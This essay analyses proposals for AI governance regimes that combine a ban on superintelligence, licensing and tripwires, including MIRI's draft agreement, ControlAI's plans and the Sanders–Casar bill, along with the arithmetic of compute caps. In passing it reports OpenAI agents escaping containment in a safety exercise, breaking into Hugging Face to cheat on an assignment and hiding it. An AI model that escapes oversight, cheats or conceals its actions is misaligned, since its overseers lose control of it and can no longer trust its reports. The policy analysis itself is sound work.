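# AI regimes that combine a ban on superintelligence, licences for lesser systems, and tripwires

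## What a hybrid regime is and who has proposed one

A hybrid regime for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules that combines a ban on superintelligence, licences for lesser systems, and tripwires. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A tripwire is a capability or behaviour, fixed in advance, whose appearance triggers a required response such as a halt to training. Advocates fear that a superintelligent system would escape human control and might cause human extinction, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one until people know how to do it safely. Most also want to keep the AI that people already use. Their proposals borrow from arms control, above all from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main proposals come from ControlAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence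 Research Institute (MIRI), an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence. No government has adopted any of them.

### What a training run is, and why its size matters

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During a training run, a computer feeds the network examples, scores its output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A network learning to recognise images, for example, gives each possible label a probability, and each adjustment raises the probability of the right label. No programmer writes down how to do the task, so developers cannot fully predict what a large model will be able to do.

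Developers usually train a general-purpose model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text, and often images, from a huge collection of data. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further, for instance to make the model follow instructions or solve harder problems. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, which doesn't change the weights. A rule that limits training therefore has to specify whether post-training counts, since a developer could otherwise stop pre-training just below the limit and call any further training post-training.

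The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that training models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini takes about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). He adds that the same work would take around a billion years if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break.

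Regulators would rather know what a model can do than how much computation went into training it, but they can't test a model until it is at least partly trained. A developer can state the size of a training run before it begins, and an inspector can check that figure against the chips. Size also tracks ability to some extent. For a given network design, more training computation reliably improves performance on well-defined measures, and Aguirre thinks larger models will almost certainly have new abilities, though nobody can predict which ones. The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make, so a state can look for the hardware. The link between size and ability is loose because better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same ability with less training computation, and some recent models do better on hard problems by computing for longer when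 they are used.

### Three pure designs and their combination

Suppose a company plans three training runs, of 10²⁰, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A government could ban all runs above a compute threshold. It could instead require a licence above a threshold, so that no large run starts until an authority has examined the plan. Or it could allow every run and step in only if tests show that a model has crossed a tripwire, such as gaining the ability to copy itself to computers outside the laboratory. The table shows how each rule, and a hybrid of all three, would apply to these runs if the licence threshold were 10²¹ FLOP and the ban threshold 10²⁴.

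| Planned run | Ban only | Licence only | Tripwire only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, with tests | Goes ahead |
| 10²³ FLOP | Goes ahead | Needs a licence | Goes ahead, with tests | Needs a licence, and a crossed tripwire stops it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Forbidden | Needs a licence | Goes ahead, with tests | Forbidden |

The designs differ most in how they treat the largest run. Under licences alone, the company can win approval with a good enough argument, and under tripwires alone it can go ahead without making one. The hybrid prohibits the run whatever the company argues, unless the rules contain an exception. In the middle run, the licence and the tripwire both apply. The company starts training but has to stop halfway through when inspectors find that the model can copy itself, even though the run is licensed and within the legal size limit.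 The ban on superintelligence would apply to any run in the table that produced a superintelligent system, even the one of 10²⁰ FLOP, though so small a run is unlikely to do so.

### The proposals since 2023

An early version dates from the autumn of 2023, shortly before the British government held the first AI Safety Summit. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture and at ControlAI, published two papers that autumn. The earlier one, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a worldwide cap on training computation that only a single international research consortium could exceed. Companies in a band below the cap would have to produce evidence that their systems were safe. The consortium would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting training runs or withdrawing models in an emergency, and regulators would regularly rehearse its use.

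*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) put this into treaty language, with two thresholds. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between that and a lower Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. A separate paragraph would ban human-level AI and superintelligence of any size. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

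Some of the treaty's drafting is rough. Estimates that Aguirre cites put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some twenty times the Moratorium Threshold. Since the treaty forbids possession and use as well as development, and has no clause for existing models, a literal reading would have outlawed a product already on sale. The lower limit, the Danger Threshold, is also dated. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question of one reasoning test, so a single answer could take as much computation as training a system at that threshold. The tripwires are underdeveloped too. States would have to prepare and test plans for a rapid halt, but the draft's example of a trigger is a run that crosses the Moratorium Threshold, and it names no particular ability that would trigger the plans. Enforcement depends on states' own reports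 of their hardware and on a promise to negotiate an agency later. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry.

ControlAI's much fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*, followed in October 2024. It has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should set up at once to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, does not undo the national rules. Phase 2, Flourishing, has the long-term goal of developing a mature science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, that engineers could use to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The blogger starship006 (2024) listed the conditions that the safety phase is meant to secure: no AIs that improve other AIs, none that can break out of their environment,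 none without known bounds on what they can do, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level. The blogger also objected that these conditions are costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. Polls that Miotti cited in 2023 suggest more public support, with 82% of respondents in favour of slowing AI development. However, those figures came from ControlAI and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which both favour tighter rules, and general support for slowing down does not show that people would accept specific costs.

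ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* summarises the plan for national lawmakers. Developers of large models, operators of large data centres and companies that build on licensed models would each need a licence. Four prohibitions similar to the four conditions above would apply to everyone, including developers too small to need a licence, and a regulator could delete a system that broke them. The upper limit is the prohibition on systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, rather than a cap on training size, so the regulator would have to judge ability directly.

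Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, published his essay in March 2025. He recommends standard accounting of computation, hard caps on it, strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems, and tiered regulation. The caps would limit how fast a system runs as well as how much computation goes into training it, which partly addresses the problem that o3 exposed. He would also steer developers towards what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that may be very capable but do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

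A public statement in October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. It proposed no mechanism for the prohibition. Two treaty drafts from 2025, both with roots in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), show what one might look like. The earlier draft accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an agency with a 15-member council to run the system, and would treat unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The drafters describe the text as illustrative and its numbers as guesses.

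In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the more developed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. These two states would form the initial Executive Council, which would be much smaller than the book's council so that it could change the rules faster. The agreement would ban training runs above a cap, require approval and monitoring for runs in a band below it, and leave small runs unrestricted. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do the monitoring and could pause an approved run if the CTB's findings caused alarm. The agreement would also track AI chips and restrict research that makes dangerous systems cheaper to train. Existing models would stay in use.

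Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, still presents it as an example and describes a gradual route, in which the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verified limits. The idea has since reached legislatures but has not become law. In September 2026 members of the US Congress unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and a related bill reached the UK Parliament. Protesters at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco were still asking for a US–China treaty a week before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*.

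### Why the drafters reject a single layer

Scher and colleagues argue that licensing alone fails because nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, that is, make its goals reliably match human values. A regulator can therefore either refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or approve some on evidence it cannot properly judge. This objection applies to the licences in a hybrid regime only if approval depends on proof of alignment. Under the MIRI agreement it mostly does not, because the cap keeps licensed systems small and inspectors check that developers use only methods on an approved list. Miotti's version relies more on the developer's evidence of safety, so the objection applies to it more strongly.

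Miotti's case against tripwires was a criticism of responsible scaling policies, the voluntary rules under which AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and tighten safeguards when they find them. He objected that companies can break their own rules, that development goes on until an auditor finds danger, and that no one has a remedy ready when a test comes back positive. He also argued that the tests require a complete list of dangerous abilities, a complete list of scenarios and reliable measurements, none of which exist. Much of this concerns voluntary policies. A legislature could make the tests compulsory, order a halt after a bad result and require the developer to prove safety first. But a law could not make the tests reliable, so a hybrid's tripwires would share that weakness. A hybrid can tolerate it better, since a missed warning would concern a model below the cap.

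Scher and colleagues also argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, others may be able to run it, and governments would have to police everyday use as well as training. A model that could do AI research might also discover algorithms that make limits on chips useless. They therefore prefer a halt well before the danger point, whose location nobody knows. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti likewise urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

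A ban on superintelligence by itself has the opposite defect, because it prohibits an outcome that inspectors might not recognise until it was too late to prevent. A cap on training size gives the ban an earlier and more measurable boundary. Licences for systems below the cap leave room for useful work and let inspectors watch for systems that are more capable than their size suggests.

How much of this a reader accepts depends largely on how great they think the danger is. Scher and colleagues treat a 10% chance of extinction as enough to justify the whole structure, and they acknowledge its drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, costs to industry, the end of the American technological lead, and surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes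 to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the chance lower, as the other 62% did, or who expects alignment research to succeed soon, could reasonably settle for licences and tripwires without a cap.

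## The ban on superintelligence and the problem of defining it

A ban on superintelligence needs to be worded so that developers know which systems it covers and inspectors know what counts as a breach. The main texts differ on both points, and their sponsors have changed some of the wording within a few weeks.

### What the texts prohibit

Under Article I of the MIRI agreement, a state may not develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", or seek to do so, and must prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Because the ban covers seeking superintelligence, a government that opens a project to build it breaks the agreement at once, even if the project fails. Evidence of that aim is sometimes public. Miotti, in a 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the company as a superintelligence research company before anything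 else. But a developer can easily change how it describes its goal. Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, complain that Anthropic already uses a euphemism, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Article II defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition depends on what a system could do and includes no test score or list of skills. In their introduction, Scher and colleagues use a more familiar description, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's definition would also cover a system that lacked a few human skills but could still kill everyone. The treaty defines AI itself broadly, as any computational system that does tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Scher and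 colleagues concede that this may be too broad and that spellcheckers should fall outside it. They chose a broad definition because they regard superintelligence as a "moving target", and a ban confined to machine learning might encourage researchers to look for another route to it.

ControlAI's summary for lawmakers proposes prohibiting systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, but does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or how many tasks are enough to count as general. The organisation's more recent language sets a higher bar. Leahy and Alfour write of systems able to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity", and Miotti's essay describes AIs that are vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. A system could surpass any individual at a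 desk job and still fall well short of this bar.

The American bill defines superintelligence in two parts, and a system that meets either one is covered. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill in early September 2026. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first part covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second part covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The wording was narrower by 23 September, when they introduced the bill. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed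 human performance "across most domains", or to be able to destroy or disempower humanity. It also omits the phrase about easy modification and mentions only overthrowing the government, not undermining it.

The meaning of "superintelligence" has also become less clear. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, and that American documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. A statute that used the word without defining it could now refer to almost any AI.

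### One model under each definition

Suppose a company has a model that beats most people at most written tasks, such as drafting contracts, answering medical questions, writing software and solving mathematical problems. But when working alone, it loses track of its plan after a day or so, and a person has to correct it.

| Definition | Does it cover the model? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
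| MIRI agreement | No | The model can't carry out a long plan against human opposition |
| ControlAI, summary for lawmakers | Unclear | Whether "general tasks" include projects that last for weeks |
| ControlAI, 2026 wording | No | The model outdoes individuals at some work, not humanity |
| Sanders–Casar, early September | Yes | Matching people across a broad range of tasks is enough |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Unclear | Whether written work makes up "most domains" |

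The model's weakness at long projects puts it outside the MIRI definition, because destroying humanity would take sustained, unsupervised action. But what a model "could" do depends on circumstances. A thousand copies, with software that stored their plans and restarted them when they lost track, might do what one copy cannot. The early Sanders–Casar wording addressed this by including systems that someone could easily modify. The MIRI agreement leaves the question to whoever judges what the system "could" do.

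The early September wording probably covers the strongest models of late 2026 as well as this imaginary one. It requires only parity across a broad range, and the person used for comparison need not be an expert. Leahy and Alfour write that people use AI for a majority of software development tasks and increasingly for mathematics, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is already superhuman at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. Del Schlangen made a similar objection to the bill in November, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), arguing that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

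Casar has denied that this is the intention. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," he said, as Barrett reported. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says more cautiously that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Under the later wording, a developer would have a reasonable defence, because most human work involves people, physical objects or responsibilities that last for months, and a model that excels at examinations may do little of it. A regulator could reply that the bill refers to cognitive performance, which examinations are supposed to measure. The outcome would depend on how an official or a court interpreted the word "domains".

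The second half of the early wording could also have covered existing models. Miotti's essay quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's and Cyber Command's classified systems within hours. Someone might call that an ability to undermine the government, but it is far from an ability to overthrow it, which the later wording requires. The MIRI agreement would leave existing models in use, so its definition is plainly not meant to include them.

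### Why the MIRI agreement also forbids steps towards superintelligence

A state that waited for a system to meet the Article II definition would be too late to obey Article I. Article I therefore also prohibits activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Nobody knows where the danger point lies, so a developer might cross it by accident while trying only to build a somewhat better model.

They contrast this with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, part of a 1983 convention on inhumane weapons. The protocol bans the use in combat, and the transfer to anyone, of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't stop a state from testing such a laser or making one by accident. That gap is tolerable because a blinding laser harms nobody until someone fires it. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system could act without anyone deciding to use it, which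 would make its mere existence dangerous. The laser protocol can also rely on the designer's purpose, which is a poor guide for AI because a company may train a model to write software and find that it has also learned to attack networks.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires less of its members. Its first article bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or helping others make them. Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. They regard a single superintelligence, built by anyone, as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so a rule that failed four times would be useless. Parties to their agreement must therefore help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop development in states that haven't joined.

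"Materially advance" is a vague phrase, and a strict reader could apply it to a university course in machine learning. The agreement limits it by adding "as described in this Agreement", and Articles IV to IX specify the activities, which include training above set sizes, running large clusters of chips without monitoring, and certain kinds of research. This gives the ban definite content on any given day, but the Coalition Technical Body can elaborate and modify the list, so a company can't be sure that work it may do this year will still be lawful next year.

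### Why ControlAI would ban superintelligence rather than data centres

Some politicians would rather ban something visible, such as data centres. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and the right-wing activist Steve Bannon have both opposed new ones. Leahy and Alfour reject an American ban on building them.

They argue first that it would not achieve its aim, because companies that could not build data centres would spend the money on better algorithms, which have mattered about as much as larger scale. They cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. The example concerns one small model, so it doesn't establish how quickly the cost of a frontier system will fall. They also argue that companies could use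 the many data centres that already exist, or build in the United Arab Emirates or China, and that Chinese firms such as Alibaba, which openly pursue superintelligence, would carry on.

The other reason concerns national power. Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", meaning the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building it, including chips and existing AI systems. Precursors have military, scientific and economic uses, and a country that gave them up unilaterally would weaken itself in the hope that its rivals would follow. They think a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence unilaterally, since a system that nobody can control threatens the government that owns it as much as any other. So they propose that each state ban superintelligence immediately, and restrict precursors only through international agreements that take effect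 when enough states have joined.

This reasoning can be challenged on its own terms. If better algorithms might allow a company to build superintelligence in an existing data centre, a domestic ban would be hard to enforce without monitoring precursors, namely that data centre and the research done there. Leahy and Alfour accept that precursors need to be regulated and monitored. They disagree with people who want to ban data centres about which controls to adopt, and above all about whether one country should adopt the costly ones before others do. By their test the Sanders–Casar bill is mixed, because it would ban superintelligence but also pause advanced AI development in the United States while China remained free to continue.

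### Whether anyone could recognise superintelligence in time

Sam Raus, an opinion columnist, makes the simplest objection to a ban in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that no technical, scientific or legal definition would show when a model had reached superintelligence. He argues that a ban would therefore rest on "flimsy metrics" and would in practice stop all improvement.

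A reply to Miotti, also published in Persuasion, raises a more basic objection. Its writer, who has experience as a computer scientist, regards intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. The writer draws on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal ones. The writer concedes that Gardner's list is open to dispute, but maintains that intelligence covers a range of competences, some of which may be impossible to quantify. Tests of single skills don't solve the problem. A model may pass a bar examination, which largely tests recall of the law, without being competent to practise, because lawyers' daily work is different from answering examination questions.

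The possibility that intelligence is not a single quantity is a serious problem for any definition that compares a machine with "human cognitive performance", as the first half of the Sanders–Casar definition does. It is less of a problem for the MIRI definition, because whether a system could destroy humanity has an answer either way. But nobody could safely run the test that would settle it. Inspectors would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities such as hacking, long-term planning and deceiving people, and a capable system might not cooperate with them. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios, they also tried to hide the cheating.

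Drafters must therefore choose which of two errors to risk. A ban tied to abilities that examiners can measure now will tend to cover products already on sale, as Schlangen complains. Tying it to the power to overthrow governments or kill everyone spares those products, but inspectors may have no proof of a breach until the danger is present. Scher and colleagues deliberately risk banning too much because they want a halt well before the danger point. Raus is right that such a ban would stop much of the improvement in general models, though the drafters would say that this is intended.

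### Whether the danger justifies the loss

The Persuasion reply also disputes the danger itself. Its writer argues that programs that write better programs are nothing new. Early languages such as Fortran spared programmers from writing machine instructions by hand, and giving orders to a chatbot in English is the latest stage of the same development. The writer also argues that self-improvement cannot accelerate for ever, because almost every real-world process reaches a point where it stops, and finds it preposterous that machines would spontaneously acquire their own goals and decide to exterminate people. The reply adds that AI systems have become easier to understand, since users can read a chatbot's displayed reasoning.

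The point about limits is sound but does not go far enough, because the case for a ban requires only that AI improve beyond the level at which people could keep control, not that it improve endlessly. The point about transparency is weaker. A chatbot's displayed reasoning is text that the model produces, and reading it is different from knowing how the weights produced it. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. On goals, the Hugging Face episode partly supports both sides. The agents showed no hostility to humanity and were pursuing an assignment that people had given them, but they used means that, as they acknowledged to one another, their supervisors had ruled out.

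Some people inside the industry disagree with the writer about the odds. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). His statement accompanied the bill, whose sponsors had good reason to choose supporters with alarming views, so it shows that some engineers hold such views but not how common they are.

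Critics also argue that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of better AI. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine against natural and artificial viruses. The Persuasion writer adds that better AI might help avert asteroid strikes, climate change and supply chain collapse, and thinks the technology is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Raus worries that American companies would stop improving the models that defend computer networks while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept going. He would instead enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, with narrow amendments where they fall short.

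Supporters of a ban answer that most of the benefits come from systems below superintelligence. The MIRI agreement would protect narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and Leahy and Alfour cite AlphaFold, which has enabled breakthroughs in biology, as an example of the technology they want to keep. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defence would keep up with attack. Biological weapons may remain cheaper to make than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, as perhaps in computer security, attackers may have the new tools before anyone has repaired the old systems. Existing criminal law punishes people after the harm, so it offers little protection against an event that leaves no one to prosecute. The supporters' answer is still incomplete, because a universal vaccine might need a general system more capable than today's, and the MIRI agreement would delay it,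 possibly for decades.

The Persuasion writer wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. That amounts to licensing without a ban on superintelligence, so the dispute is over whether any system should be ineligible for approval.

### What the ban needs from the other layers

If Article I were the only provision, an inspector enforcing it would have to show that a system could destroy humanity, or that its builders wanted one that could. Under the full agreement, the inspector can instead show that a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Like the draft treaty that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the agreement presumes that an unauthorised run above this threshold aims at superintelligence, so the inspector doesn't have to prove what the system can do.

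Inspectors could also look for the hardware behind such a run. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Data centres for training and running powerful models use as much electricity as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025, but such images cannot show whether a model has passed human ability in most domains.

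Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a federal department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Supervising destruction makes sense for a system that merely exceeds people at most tasks, but much less sense for one that can disempower humanity. A system able to overthrow the federal government could presumably resist a federal department, so officials would have to act on earlier warning signs, before the system met the definition of superintelligence.

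The general ban also covers what the size limits miss, such as a dangerous project that stays below every FLOP threshold by using a more efficient method. The authorities would have to judge such a project by ability and intent, without the numerical limits that make the rest of the agreement enforceable. Scher and colleagues expect that such a method would require revising the agreement and could make enforcement much harder. Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence might shrink so far that monitoring becomes impossible.

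## How the compute cap is set and how it loses force

A hybrid regime relies mainly on numerical limits, because inspectors can count arithmetic operations but can't measure superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would rather limit the abilities of the finished system, but nobody can predict those with confidence before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a limit on computation applies before any such ability appears. Laws against extreme harm also need a way to identify the riskiest models, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, discuss using training computation for this.

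These arguments depend on a fairly steady link between computation and ability. The link weakens as methods improve, so a cap that is strict when it takes effect may permit far more capable systems a few years later.

### The limits in the MIRI agreement

The agreement sets three limits on the size of a training run and one on the chips that anyone may keep outside official monitoring. Its unit for chips is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

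| Limit | Size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold (the compute cap) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train above it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may do more than this much further training on an existing model |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | A run above it needs approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

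The cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a little below what developers used for strong models in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues think that models below the cap are not dangerous with the methods of that time, but they want a margin because methods will improve before any agreement takes effect. As with the ban itself, they would rather set the limit too low than too high. Arms control offers precedents for limits below the existing maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each.

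The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. Governments cannot stop people from running the many large models whose weights developers have published, but they can stop people from changing those models much. For DeepSeek-V3, the 10²³ limit allows further training with up to about a thirtieth of the computation used to train the original.

The two lowest limits, on undeclared chips and on training without approval, work together. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the coarser 8-bit format that Scher and colleagues assume. Sixteen H100s could do about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so the drafters halve this to 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The cap is a hundred times larger, so the same chips would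 need two years to reach it. Someone with 16 undeclared chips can therefore do a week-long run without approval, but a forbidden run would be impractical. The agreement counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't reduce the total by using coarser arithmetic.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they think the limit might have to fall to eight.

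### Why another proposal sets the cap a thousand times higher

Aguirre proposes his caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He would start by limiting the total computation behind any output of an AI model to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s working at once, and a cluster running at it would take about four months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. When he wrote, in March 2025, no developer had used that much computation to train a system, so the cap would not have affected existing models.

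The thousandfold gap exists mainly because the drafters want the cap to do different things. Aguirre uses it only as a backstop against runaway development of superintelligence. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, he relies on strict liability and licences. He calls a limit on computation "a somewhat blunt tool", since computation is a proxy for ability and ability a proxy for risk, and he doubts that a cap could prevent dangerous AGI unless it were quite low. Scher and colleagues don't trust regulators to judge the largest runs, so they rely on the cap for the control that Aguirre assigns to courts and licensing agencies.

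Neither figure is based on a measurement of where danger begins. Scher and colleagues call theirs a best guess, and Aguirre accepts that a higher or lower one might be justified as people learn more about how ability grows with computation. For some models the real gap between the two figures is smaller than a factor of a thousand, because Aguirre counts computation that the MIRI agreement ignores.

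Existing law falls between the two, although it imposes duties on developers of large models rather than banning the models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

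Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer train a model of a given ability with fewer FLOP. If the FLOP needed falls by a factor of r every year, a model that needs N FLOP today will need N ÷ rᵗ after t years. It becomes legal once that number drops to the cap, C, so after t years the cap allows any model that would take up to C × rᵗ FLOP today. The table applies this formula to the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for five values of r.

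| Yearly improvement (r) | Years | Factor (rᵗ) | Largest permitted run, measured by the methods in use when the cap began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 | 3 | 216 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, the effective compute allowed under the cap passes the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 is thought to have used, and a later developer would also have better methods than OpenAI had in 2023. At sixfold, a legal run after three years would be equivalent to a run larger than Aguirre's estimate for GPT, Claude and Gemini. At tenfold, the strict MIRI cap would permit by the third year what Aguirre's cap permits at the start.

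The licence band also loses force. The cap is a hundred times the Monitored Threshold, so once training methods are a hundred times more efficient, a run too small to need approval can produce a system that once required a run above the cap. That takes a little over four years if efficiency improves threefold a year, about two and a half years at sixfold, and just over a year at sixtyfold.

The limit on chips has the same problem. If improvement were threefold each year, a regulator would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after the second, and less than one after the third to keep the original protection. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether any government could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

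### How fast methods are improving

The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Other estimates are close to the central figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a figure of about threefold that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models.

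There are two reasons to think the true rate is higher. First, the 2024 study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, whereas developers have since made large gains in post-training. Second, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a common scale of ability and finds efficiency gains higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. The sixfold rate in the table is near the fast end of the 2024 interval.

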